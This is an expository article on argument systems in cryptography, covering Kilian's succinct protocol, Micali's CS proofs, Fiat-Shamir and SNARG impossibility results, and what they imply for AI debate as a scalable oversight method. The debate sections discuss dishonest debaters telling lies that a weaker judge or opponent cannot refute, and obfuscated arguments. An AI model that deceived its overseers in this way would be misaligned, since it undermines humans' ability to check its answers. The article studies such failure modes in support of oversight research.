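# Computationally sound arguments in cryptography and what they show about AI debate

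## What are a proof, an argument system and an AI debate?

In cryptography, an argument system is a procedure by which one party convinces a weaker party that a claim is true. Convincing cases for false claims exist, but the system is secure because nobody with realistic computing power can find them. AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems in which two models argue about an answer and a human judge picks the winner. Both ideas draw on the interactive proof, which theoretical computer scientists introduced in 1985, and both are meant to let a weak party check the work of a much stronger one.

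AI systems now carry out tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such systems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the main approaches. Much of the theory of debate borrows from older work on proofs.

### Interactive proofs

A mathematical proof is a fixed text that a reader can check line by line. People also establish facts through questioning, and *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) gives the example of a witness who withstands cross-examination in court. An interactive proof is a precise version of such an exchange. The *prover* tries to convince the *verifier* of a claim. The prover may have any amount of computing power, and the verifier does not trust it. The verifier has little computing power, follows the rules, and decides at the end whether to accept.

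In the simplest case, the prover sends a single message. For example, to show that 2,173 is not prime, the prover sends the factor 41, and the verifier divides 2,173 by 41. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a *witness*. NP is the class of problems in which every true claim has a short witness that a verifier can check quickly.

Some claims seem to have no short witness. One example is the claim that two graphs (networks of points and lines) differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A single relabelling would show that they match, but to show that they differ, the prover would apparently have to rule out every relabelling, and there are far too many to check.

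The verifier can avoid this difficulty by interacting with the prover. It secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles the graph's labels, and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they match, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore has a one in two chance of passing one round, and less than a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

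Goldreich's definition requires two properties of any such system:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, the verifier always accepts after interacting with the honest prover.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows. Repeating the exchange *k* times cuts the chance of error to 2^−k.

In the graph example, soundness does not depend on the prover's computing power. Even a prover that could compute forever would have to guess the verifier's choice, because the shuffled graph contains no information about it.

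### Argument systems

An argument system keeps completeness but requires only a weaker form of soundness, whose exact definition uses three technical terms. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. Theorists treat such algorithms as feasible, and those whose steps grow like 2^n as infeasible. The *security parameter*, written λ, is a number that the designer sets, much like the length of a key. A higher λ makes cheating harder and honest work somewhat slower. A probability is *negligible* if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every other inverse power of λ, as 2^−λ does.

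Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, a paper on the use of proof systems for AI oversight, state both kinds of soundness formally. In slightly simplified form, with V for the verifier and P* for a prover that may cheat, they are:

| | Statistical soundness (proofs) | Computational soundness (argument systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Against whom | every prover, with unlimited computation | every polynomial-time prover |
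| Guarantee | for every false claim x, Pr[V accepts x] ≤ δ, a small fixed error | Pr[P* names a false claim x and V accepts it] ≤ δ(λ), where δ is negligible |
| Usual basis | V's random choices | V's random choices, and the assumption that some problem is hard |

Under statistical soundness, a verifier is very unlikely to accept a false claim, however powerful the prover is. Under computational soundness, the verifier might also accept a false claim because the prover has solved a problem believed to be too hard. Many convincing exchanges for false claims may exist, but the definition requires only that a polynomial-time prover has a negligible probability of finding one. The honest prover in an argument system normally has to work in polynomial time too, so it usually starts with a witness.

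The weaker notion came out of research on secrecy. The 1985 model assumed a prover with unlimited computing power. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau's *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (1988) unified their earlier work, in which the prover's power was limited. The goal is for a prover, Peggy, to convince a verifier, Vic, that she knows a checkable secret without telling him anything about it. In the basic protocol, the secret is a choice of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Peggy writes the formula as a circuit of small truth tables, scrambles the tables, and *commits* to every entry. A commitment works like a bit written on the floor and covered with opaque tape, so that Vic cannot read it and Peggy can no longer change it. Vic then picks one of two challenges at random. Either Peggy uncovers every entry and he checks that the tables are genuine, or she uncovers one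 row of each table and he checks that the rows fit together into a computation that ends in "true". If Peggy does not know the secret, she can prepare for only one of the challenges, so Vic catches her with probability at least one half in each round.

The whole protocol depends on the tape. In one digital version of the tape, Vic supplies a large number n, whose factors he keeps secret, and a number s that is a square modulo n (arithmetic modulo n keeps only the remainder after division by n). Peggy commits to 0 by sending y² modulo n, or to 1 by sending y²s modulo n, and opens the commitment by revealing y. As a small example, suppose n = 77, s = 9 and she sends 4. She can open this as 0 by revealing y = 2. But anyone who knows that 9 is the square of 3 can work out that y = 52 opens it as 1, because 52² × 9 also leaves remainder 4. Every commitment has a false opening like this, but Peggy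 needs a square root of s to find it. For an n of many hundreds of digits, finding that root is as hard as factoring n, which no published method can do in reasonable time on existing machines.

So Vic can't be certain that Peggy has what she claims to have. If she uses this protocol to show that she has proved a theorem T, Vic will know that she has, as Brassard and colleagues put it, "either a proof of T or hot results on integer factoring". The loss is limited because Peggy would have to factor n while the protocol is running. A method that takes two weeks would be too slow to help her.

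In return, Peggy's secret is safer. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the word "argument" for any protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption. They explained that an argument system can hide the secret perfectly for every problem in NP, whereas a proof with statistical soundness very probably cannot do so for the hardest of these problems. They added that limiting the prover's computing power gives meaning to the claim "I know the factors of this number", which would be trivial from a prover that could compute anything. A later gain, shorter exchanges, matters more for supervising AI. Kilian's 1992 protocol lets a prover with an enormous witness convince a verifier in a short exchange. Chen and colleagues describe argument systems in general as trading security for efficiency.

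### AI debate

Training AI models on human feedback works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. To address this weakness, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second model help the human judge. This model would have an incentive to expose whatever is wrong with the first model's answer.

In an AI debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, perhaps instructed to choose the model that "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each model to win as often as it can. In proof terms, the debaters are the provers and the judge is the verifier.

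Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each gives only the reply that most damages the other's case, so the debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments far too large to show to anyone. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

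"AI safety via debate" proves a theorem about perfect play, with the human judge replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. A judge who works alone can answer only the questions in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a judge who checks a witness from a single model can answer those in NP. The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and, most theorists believe, many more problems, including perfect play in any board game with a modest limit on the number of moves.

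The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result does most of the work. For any problem in PSPACE, the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when a statement of this form is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the statement is that there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which H accepts. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the values that follow "there is", while Bob argues for "no" and chooses those that follow "for every". At the end the judge runs H on the values they chose. If the statement is true, Alice can always choose values that keep it true, whatever Bob does, and so win. If it is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. For example, Alice wins on the statement "there is a bit x such that for every bit y, at least one of x and y is 1" by choosing x = 1. If the last part is "x equals y" instead, Bob wins by choosing the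 bit Alice did not.

The paper's example of counting primes shows more clearly how this can help a judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in the same way, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

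A single unlimited prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The protocol Goldreich describes rewrites the claim as an equation between polynomials and tests it at random points. The debate proof leaves H unchanged, which is an advantage when the real judge is a person whose judgement nobody can write down as a formula. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

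All of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to 300 binary digits would take about 2^150 steps. Alice needs that count before she can make an honest opening statement, and Bob needs similar counts to know which half to attack. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and concede that no practical system will reach optimal play.

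Its one experiment provides little evidence about debaters who run short of computation. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player took turns revealing them with a liar who had to name a false digit in advance. But neither player could misreport a pixel, and each ran 10,000 trial continuations before every move of a very short game.

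Irving and colleagues also warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Their remedy is to use the same model on both sides. The debaters are then equal, but both still have limited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the earlier theory did not settle whether this limit would give the dishonest side an advantage.

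Real models have limited computing power, which could help either the judge or the liar in a debate. Cryptography suggests that it should help the judge, because in an argument system the limit prevents a cheating prover from finding a false proof that the verifier would accept. But a debate judge depends on the honest debater to find the flaw in a false case, and that search may also be too hard, as it is with what researchers call an obfuscated argument.

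## How does Kilian's protocol make a short argument convincing?

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol was the first *succinct* argument system: its messages are much shorter, and much faster to check, than the full evidence for the claim. It works for every problem in NP. The prover starts with a witness, which may run to gigabytes, and rewrites it as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a format in which a false claim produces errors almost everywhere. The prover then sends a short fingerprint, the root of a Merkle tree, that fixes the rewritten text, and the verifier checks the text in a few random places. Kilian's full protocol also hides the witness, as Brassard and colleagues' does, but its shortness doesn't come from that feature.

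### Spreading an error across a proof

Spot checks don't work on an ordinary proof, because one wrong step is enough to prove a falsehood. Sudan, in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009), recalls the joke proofs that 1 = 2, which hide a single mistake among correct lines. Logical formulas have the same problem. Suppose a formula has n clauses, each involving three variables, and the prover claims that some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. A verifier who checks one random clause needs to read only three values. But for some false claims, there are values that satisfy every clause except one, so the check finds the error with probability 1/n. With a million clauses, the verifier must repeat the check about 700,000 times for an even chance of finding the error.

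The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, states that proofs for every problem in NP can be rewritten in a format that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof is at most polynomially longer than the original. A correctly written proof of a true claim always passes. If the claim is false, every possible text fails with at least some constant probability, and the verifier can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as it likes by repeating the test.

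The known proofs of this theorem are hard, but a toy example shows how a change of format can spread an error. Suppose the prover claims that a million equations have a common solution. Each unknown is 0 or 1, and each equation specifies whether the sum of certain unknowns is even or odd. If the prover sends values for the unknowns, they may violate only one equation, which the verifier would probably miss.

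So the prover instead writes out a table with one entry for every possible set of unknowns, which is 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coin landed heads. The total is a new equation about whether a certain set of unknowns has an even or odd sum, which the verifier can check by reading one entry. If the prover's values violate any of the original equations, even only one in a million, the new equation fails with probability exactly 1/2, because including or leaving out a violated equation switches the total between right and wrong.

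A cheating prover might fill the table with entries that no choice of values for the unknowns could produce. The verifier therefore also picks two random sets of unknowns and reads the entry for each, then the entry for the set of unknowns that belong to exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the third entry is 0 when the first two agree and 1 when they differ. A table that nearly always passes this test must agree with a genuine one almost everywhere.

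These equations are easy to solve, so nobody needs such a proof for them. The table is also large, with 2^n entries for n unknowns. Practical constructions handle harder equations and use much more compact encodings.

### Fixing the proof before the questions

A PCP by itself does not shorten the exchange. Micali, who independently found essentially the same construction as Kilian, points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) that a verifier who receives the PCP has to read every bit just to be sure which one is the i-th, and the PCP is longer than the witness it came from. If the prover instead keeps the PCP and sends only the few bits that the test needs, a dishonest prover can "cheat successfully with probability 1", as Micali notes. In the toy example, a prover who sees which entry the verifier wants, and knows that it should be 1, can answer 1 without ever having written a table,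 whether or not the equations have a solution.

Hiding the questions from the prover does not prevent cheating. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2017) recounts a proposal in which the verifier encrypts the positions it wants to read, and the prover computes the answers without learning the positions. Other researchers pointed out that a cheating prover could still "zigzag", answering different questions from different strings. If the encryption allows arbitrary computation on hidden data, the prover can run its whole cheating strategy on the encrypted questions. The verifier therefore needs assurance that all the answers come from the same string, and that the prover chose this string before receiving the questions.

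A Merkle tree provides it. The tree uses a *collision-resistant hash function*, which turns a long input into a short output, 32 bytes in the examples here. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output.

Suppose the string has eight pieces, numbered 0 to 7. The prover hashes piece 0 with piece 1, piece 2 with piece 3, and so on, which gives four values. It hashes these in pairs to get two values, then hashes those two to get the root, which it sends to the verifier. To open piece 3, the prover sends that piece with its *authentication path*, which consists of piece 2, the hash of pieces 0 and 1, and the value that covers pieces 4 to 7. The verifier hashes piece 3 with piece 2, hashes the result with each of the other two values in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Each doubling of the string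 adds one value to the path, so a string of 2^30 pieces, about a billion, has paths of 30 values.

Suppose a prover could open piece 3 in two different ways under the same root. The verifier's two calculations would start from different values and end at the same one. At some step, two different inputs must have given the same output, so the two openings together contain a collision.

### The four messages

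Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, set out the protocol as four messages:

1. *Hash key.* The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends the prover the key that identifies it.
2. *Root.* The prover turns its witness into a PCP, builds a Merkle tree over the PCP and sends the root.
3. *Random positions.* The verifier tosses coins and sends the results, which determine the positions that the PCP test will read.
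4. *Openings.* The prover sends the bits at those positions, each with its authentication path.

The verifier accepts if every path leads to the root and the bits pass the PCP test.

The order of the messages matters. The verifier picks the hash function because, for any single function that shortens its input, there is a short program that prints a collision, even if nobody knows how to write it. Choosing the function at random from a large family prevents the prover from relying on a collision prepared in advance. The prover must send the root before it learns the positions because, as Micali observes, it could otherwise cheat with certainty. It would put suitable bits at those positions, fill the rest with anything, and hash the result.

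The verifier sends only random choices and keeps no secrets, so anyone who later reads the four messages can run the same checks. But those readers have reason to believe the claim only if they trust that the positions were chosen at random, after the prover sent the root.

An idealised example gives a sense of the savings. Suppose the PCP has 2^30 bits, which is about 134 megabytes. Each test reads 3 bits and catches a false claim half the time. The verifier runs 40 independent tests, so the chance that a false claim survives them all is 2^−40, about one in a trillion. The prover has to open 120 bits, each with a path of 30 hashes of 32 bytes:

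120 × 30 × 32 = 115,200 bytes

The other messages add very little, so the prover sends about 115 kilobytes instead of 134 megabytes, and the verifier computes 3,600 hashes. For a PCP about a thousand times longer (2^40 bits, or 137 gigabytes), the same 40 tests would need 154 kilobytes. Micali's version puts a whole block of bits at each leaf of the tree, which shortens the paths. With 32-byte blocks, the prover in the first example would send about 88 kilobytes.

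The prover saves no work, since it must still write out the whole PCP and compute about a billion hashes. The PCP in the example is also optimistic. A three-bit test by Johan Håstad comes close to catching false claims half the time, but *Sound 3-Query PCPPs Are Long* (2009) describes the length of the proofs the test requires as a "(very large) polynomial". Designers of usable systems accept more openings per test to get a shorter PCP.

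### Where the prover's limit enters

The error of 2^−40 in the example does not depend on the prover's computing power, because once a string is fixed, random tests catch a false claim at the same rate no matter who wrote it. The limit on the prover's computing power matters only for whether the root fixes a string.

Collisions must exist, because each step up the tree turns 64 bytes into 32. There are 2^512 possible inputs and only 2^256 possible outputs, so on average 2^256 inputs share each output.

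A prover with unlimited computation could make the verifier accept any claim, even a false one, without having a PCP. It could send 32 arbitrary bytes as the root, wait for the positions, work out which bits would pass the test, and then search for paths that lead from those bits to the root. If the hash function scatters its outputs as a random function would, such paths almost certainly exist for any bits at any positions. The verifier would find nothing wrong in the four messages and would accept.

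A prover with realistic computing power can't carry out this search. For a well-designed function with 32-byte outputs, finding even one collision takes about 2^128 evaluations by the best general method. The honest prover never needs a collision, because it opens each position to the bit that is really there.

### The proof by rewinding

This does not yet prove that the protocol is sound. The prover has sent only 32 bytes, and the verifier sees only a few openings of one tree. A clever prover might answer most challenges without having any particular string behind the root, and without ever opening the same position in two ways. To rule this out, cryptographers use *rewinding*. They treat the cheating prover as a program, save its state just after it has sent the root, and run it from that point repeatedly on different challenges. The real verifier can't do this and doesn't need to, because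 the repeated runs are a thought experiment to show that a prover who cheats successfully could be used to find collisions.

Kilian's analysis was informal. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2008) analysed a version of the protocol in detail, but only for PCPs with certain properties. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proved a bound that holds for every PCP.

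Their procedure starts with a blank string of length ℓ, the length of the PCP. It picks a random challenge, runs the prover on it and, if all the paths are valid, copies the revealed bits into the string. It does this N times. Then it gives the prover one more random challenge, as the real verifier would. If the verifier accepts the answer, at least one of the following has happened:

- *The prover opened a position to a different bit from the one in the string.* The procedure now has two valid openings of the same position, and so a collision.
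- *The prover opened a position that is still blank.* Suppose a valid answer reveals a given position with probability δ. The probability that N runs all miss it and the last one reveals it is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is never more than 1/N. A position that comes up often is almost certainly filled in already, and one that comes up rarely is unlikely to matter. Over all ℓ positions, the probability is at most ℓ/N.
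- *Every revealed bit matches the string.* In this case the reassembled string itself passes the PCP test on this challenge. If the claim is false, the probability of this is at most the error of the PCP, because the procedure finished the string before it drew the challenge.

Setting N = ℓ/ε, where ε is any small number, gives the theorem:

Pr[V accepts a false claim] ≤ (PCP error) + (probability of finding a collision) + ε

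The middle term refers to a collision finder that runs for about ℓ/ε times as long as the cheating prover. In the 134-megabyte example, with ε = 2^−40, this factor is about 2^70. So the proof protects the verifier only if finding collisions is infeasible even with vastly more computing time than the cheating prover has. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues leave open whether this factor can be reduced without a stronger assumption about the hash function.

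Rewinding also assumes that the procedure can copy the prover's state. This works for ordinary programs, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a quantum prover's answer may damage its state. Kilian's protocol needs a number of answers equal to at least a fixed fraction of the PCP's length. Earlier quantum techniques could record only a constant number, because for a prover that succeeds with probability ε, the guaranteed probability of recording k answers was about ε^(2k−1).

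Chiesa, Ma and colleagues found a way to repair the state after each reading, so the procedure can record as many answers as it needs. They proved that the unmodified protocol is secure against quantum provers if the hash function is "collapsing", a property at least as strong as collision resistance. Such functions exist if Learning with Errors, a well-studied problem about noisy linear equations, is hard for quantum computers.

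### From soundness to knowledge

The reassembled string is also useful when the claim is true. Many PCPs have a decoding method that recovers a witness from any string that passes the test often enough. Rewinding the prover to reassemble the string and then decoding it produces a witness, even though each conversation contains only a tiny part of the PCP.

This gives Kilian's protocol *knowledge soundness*. The formal definition requires an *extractor*, an algorithm that can run the prover repeatedly within a time limit. The knowledge error is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier but the extractor fails to produce a valid witness. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues bound the knowledge error by the same sum as before, with the PCP's own knowledge error in place of its soundness error. Knowledge soundness implies ordinary soundness, because a false claim has no witness to extract.

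Chiesa, Ma and colleagues show that 6ℓ·log(2|Σ|) valid answers are enough for the extractor, where |Σ| is the number of different symbols in the PCP's alphabet. For the 134-megabyte PCP, that is roughly ten billion answers. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability 2ε, the extractor can almost certainly use that many answers to rebuild a PCP that passes its test with probability at least ε/2. A verifier who takes part in one conversation learns that the prover has a witness, but gets far too few answers to reconstruct it.

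Bitansky and colleagues give an example in which ordinary soundness would be worthless. A client stores a large database with an untrusted company and keeps only the database's Merkle root. Later the client asks the company to compute something from the data and prove the result is correct. Suppose the company proves only that *there exists* a database with this root that gives this result. Because collisions exist, many databases share the root, and some may give a wrong result, so the claim can be true even if the result is wrong for the client's data. Knowledge soundness also guarantees that the company actually *has* such a database. Since the company can't find a second database with the same root, it must have used the client's own.

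### Why such short proofs need a limited prover

In *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, Goldreich and Håstad (1997) gave strong evidence that a better design could not remove the reliance on a limited prover. They studied proofs with statistical soundness and showed that if such a proof is short, a computer can solve the underlying problem fairly quickly without any prover. In their four theorems, n is the length of the claim, c = c(n) is a limit on the number of bits, poly(n) is some fixed power of n, and O(…) hides a constant factor.

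| What has at most c bits | Time in which a computer can solve the problem |
|---|---|
| All messages together, and also the verifier's coin tosses | 2^O(c) · poly(n), with no randomness |
| All messages together | 2^O(c) · poly(n), with randomness |
| The prover's messages, if the verifier sends all its coin tosses openly | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), with randomness |
| The prover's messages, in any interactive proof | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), with randomness and an oracle that answers NP questions in one step |

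Under a strong assumption about the hash function, Kilian's protocol needs only *polylogarithmic* communication, which means that c grows like a fixed power of log n. If every problem in NP had a statistically sound proof that short, then all of them could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which grows like 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k. The hardest problems in NP seem to require exponential time, which is far longer, and Goldreich and Håstad note that researchers widely believe that quasi-polynomial time is not enough. If this belief is correct, statistically sound proofs cannot be this short for every problem in NP, but nobody has proved it. The argument also concerns only growth rates, so it does not rule out a statistically sound proof of 115 kilobytes for some particular claim.

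The last row of the table is weaker because verifiers with secret coins can work with very short answers. In the protocol for showing that two graphs differ, the prover sends a single bit in each round. If the third row held for such protocols, it would give a fast algorithm for a problem that Goldreich and Håstad regarded as hard. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson later gave the first evidence that for the hardest NP problems, an interactive prover can't send much less than the ordinary witness, even when the verifier has secret coins.

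The proofs of these bounds also show why the bounds don't apply to argument systems. Goldreich and Håstad represent all possible conversations between prover and verifier as a tree and calculate its value backwards from the end. A finished conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. At each earlier step, the value is the average over the verifier's random choices if it is the verifier's turn, or the highest value that any message can reach if it is the prover's. The value at the start is therefore the probability that the best possible prover convinces the verifier. With statistical soundness, this probability is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so calculating it shows whether the claim is true.

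If the messages have at most c bits in total, the tree has at most about 2^c branching points, and a computer can work through it in the time listed in the table. The verifier may toss far more than c coins, but a random sample of about c·2^c possible sequences of tosses is enough for a good estimate.

The same calculation can't distinguish true claims from false ones in Kilian's protocol. It takes the highest value at each of the prover's moves over all possible messages, however hard they are to find, including openings that depend on collisions. The value at the start is therefore close to 1 for both true and false claims.

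## What did Micali's CS proofs add?

Silvio Micali's computationally sound proofs, or CS proofs, combine a PCP with a Merkle tree, as Kilian's protocol does. But in a CS proof, the prover can prove the result of any computation it has run, without first finding a witness in the usual sense, and it does so in a single message that anyone can check later. Micali presented the idea at a conference in 1994 and published the full version in 2000.

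As in any argument system, false statements may have proofs in Micali's system, but these proofs are "practically impossible to find". He calls such systems "deliberately inconsistent" and argues that the inconsistency does little harm, because the designer can make cheating require as much computation as necessary by raising the security parameter k.

A CS proof is therefore convincing only if the reader also believes that whatever produced it had limited computing power. Micali imagines a walker on a beach who finds a valid CS proof of a favourite statement, written in the sand by wind and waves. The walker can still trust the proof if the whole universe, treated as a computer that has run for billions of years, would be very unlikely to have found a valid CS proof of a false statement.

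Limiting the prover's computation also lets the verifier check more claims. A prover with unlimited computation can convince a polynomial-time verifier only of claims in PSPACE. A suitably limited CS prover can convince it of claims about any problem solvable in exponential time, which most theorists believe is a larger class. Micali admits this looks paradoxical. He explains that a powerful prover is both a useful ally and a dangerous enemy, so the verifier can accept more from a prover whose ability to deceive is limited.

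### Three demands on a proof

Micali measures the cost of a proof against the cost of deciding, by which he means establishing that a statement is true without anyone's help. He makes three demands:

- *Checking must be far cheaper than deciding.* If deciding takes t steps, the time to check may grow only like a fixed power of log t. This must hold for every theorem, including those that are fairly easy to decide.
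- *Proving must cost about as much as deciding.* The prover's time may be at most polynomial in t, and the verifier must accept every true claim that the honest prover proves. Micali calls this pair of conditions *feasible completeness*.
- *One system must cover every provable statement.* This includes anything that follows from a fixed set of axioms, and more generally anything that some program can confirm.

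Ordinary NP proofs may fail the second demand. Micali's example is a problem that an algorithm can decide in n^(log n) steps, although finding a witness might take about 2^n. For n = 64, at a billion steps per second, deciding would take about a minute and finding the witness about 585 years. Similarly, a person might become convinced of a theorem after a few months of work, yet be unable to find in a lifetime an explanation that a reader with a limited attention span could follow. Micali says only that such a gap is conceivable. It does not seem to occur for the hardest problems in NP, because a method for deciding them also lets one build a witness piece by piece.

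For example, fast tests can establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A person who has run such a test knows the number is not prime, but can't explain why simply by naming a factor.

An honest debater could be in the same position. It might reach the right answer through a long calculation but have no short case for it that the judge could follow, so it could lose the debate. The theorem in "AI safety via debate" avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computation. Feasible completeness deals with it directly, since any prover that can work out an answer can also prove it, provided it can do polynomially more computation.

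Micali meets his demands by changing what counts as evidence. Every claim takes the form "program M, run on input x, outputs y after t steps", and the evidence is the complete record of the run. The verifier doesn't need to know why the answer is y, and the record may not show it.

However, the proof covers only the execution of the program, "no matter what A is supposed to do", as Micali writes of an algorithm A. In the prime-counting debate, Alice could prove that a certain program outputs 172, but the judge would need some other reason to believe that the program counts primes correctly. Similarly, a CS proof about a neural network could show that the network produced a given answer, but not that the answer is true.

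### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier sends random positions after it receives the root of the Merkle tree. Micali removes this exchange with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986 to turn an interactive identification protocol into a digital signature scheme. The prover computes the verifier's random choices itself, by hashing its own root:

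1. It runs M on x and keeps the record of the run.
2. It rewrites the record as a PCP and builds a Merkle tree over it, which gives a root R.
3. It hashes the claim together with R. The output replaces the verifier's coin tosses and so determines which positions to open.
4. It sends R and the openings.

The verifier recomputes the hash from step 3 to find the positions, then checks the openings as before. The prover still can't know the positions until it has a root. If it then changes any bit of the PCP, the root changes, and so do the positions.

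Unlike a saved conversation from Kilian's protocol, a CS proof contains everything a later reader needs to recompute which positions to check. Micali suggests that a customer could pay a supercomputing company for a long calculation and ask for a CS proof with the result. Mathematicians could publish a CS proof with a theorem that depends on a large computer search.

### The random oracle model and repeated attempts

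To prove that this method is sound, Micali treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that everyone can query. It returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can learn anything about an output without querying the oracle on the corresponding input.

In this model, soundness doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A cheating prover may do unlimited computation, as long as it makes a limited number of queries. Micali proves that if k is large enough for the length of the claim, a prover that makes at most 2^(k/8) queries succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/16). With k = 1,024, a prover that makes 2^128 queries succeeds with probability at most 2^−64.

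The limit on queries is necessary because a cheating prover can now test faulty proofs in private. It can build a tree over a faulty PCP, hash the root and see which positions it would have to open. If those openings would fail, it can change one bit and try again.

In the earlier 134-megabyte example, a false claim passes all 40 tests with probability 2^−40. Kilian's prover gets only one attempt in each conversation, but in the one-message version a cheating prover can keep trying new roots until one works, which takes about 2^40 attempts on average. A machine that tries a billion roots per second would need about 18 minutes.

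The remedy is to run more tests. With 128 tests, the same machine would need about 10^22 years. The prover must then open 384 bits, which takes 384 × 30 × 32 = 368,640 bytes, or about 369 kilobytes instead of 115.

### From the ideal hash function to a real one

Real systems replace the oracle with a hash function such as SHA-256, whose code is public. Micali conjectured that suitable functions would work in his construction. He also warned that such a replacement can fail, because Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had built schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place.

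A theorem published in 2010 helps to explain why nobody has settled Micali's conjecture with a standard proof. It concerns *SNARGs* (succinct non-interactive arguments), which are short one-message argument systems like Micali's. Cryptographers usually prove a system secure with a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any successful cheating prover into a way of breaking some assumption. The rewinding proof for Kilian's protocol, for example, turns a cheating prover into a collision finder. A reduction is *black-box* if it runs the cheating prover without using its code.

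An assumption is *falsifiable* if an efficient referee can play a game against an attacker and tell whether the attacker has won. "Factoring is hard" is falsifiable, because the referee can multiply two large primes and check any factors the attacker returns. Almost all common cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable. Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, showed that no black-box reduction can prove a SNARG for NP secure from any falsifiable assumption. Part of the difficulty is that a prover cheats by getting a false claim accepted, and an efficient referee may be unable to tell that the claim is false.

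Kilian's protocol escapes this barrier because it uses four messages. The barrier does not show that SNARGs are insecure. According to the lecture slides *SNARGs via Prop Proofs*, it covers only black-box reductions and only *adaptive* soundness, in which the prover may choose its false claim after seeing the hash function. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) has since extended the barrier to some systems in which the false claim is fixed in advance.

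Other researchers have looked for ways around the barrier, with mixed results:

- Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, studied versions of Micali's construction that replace the Merkle tree with other commitment schemes. Some schemes make the construction unsound with every hash function. With another, they proved it sound without an oracle, but only for claims fixed in advance and under strong assumptions.
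- Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, gave a proof that uses the cheating prover in a non-black-box way. It relies partly on a conjecture about polynomials. Within five months one of its authors, in Lombardi (2026), *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis*, found families of polynomials for which the underlying hypothesis fails.
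- Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, built a SNARG on the assumption that a weak system of arithmetic cannot prove certain theorems.

### The 2025 attack

Before 2025, the known failures of the Fiat–Shamir method all involved some artificial component. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), for example, Goldwasser and Kalai constructed secure identification schemes that the method turns into insecure signature schemes, whatever hash function it uses. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a type of argument system that companies were already using.

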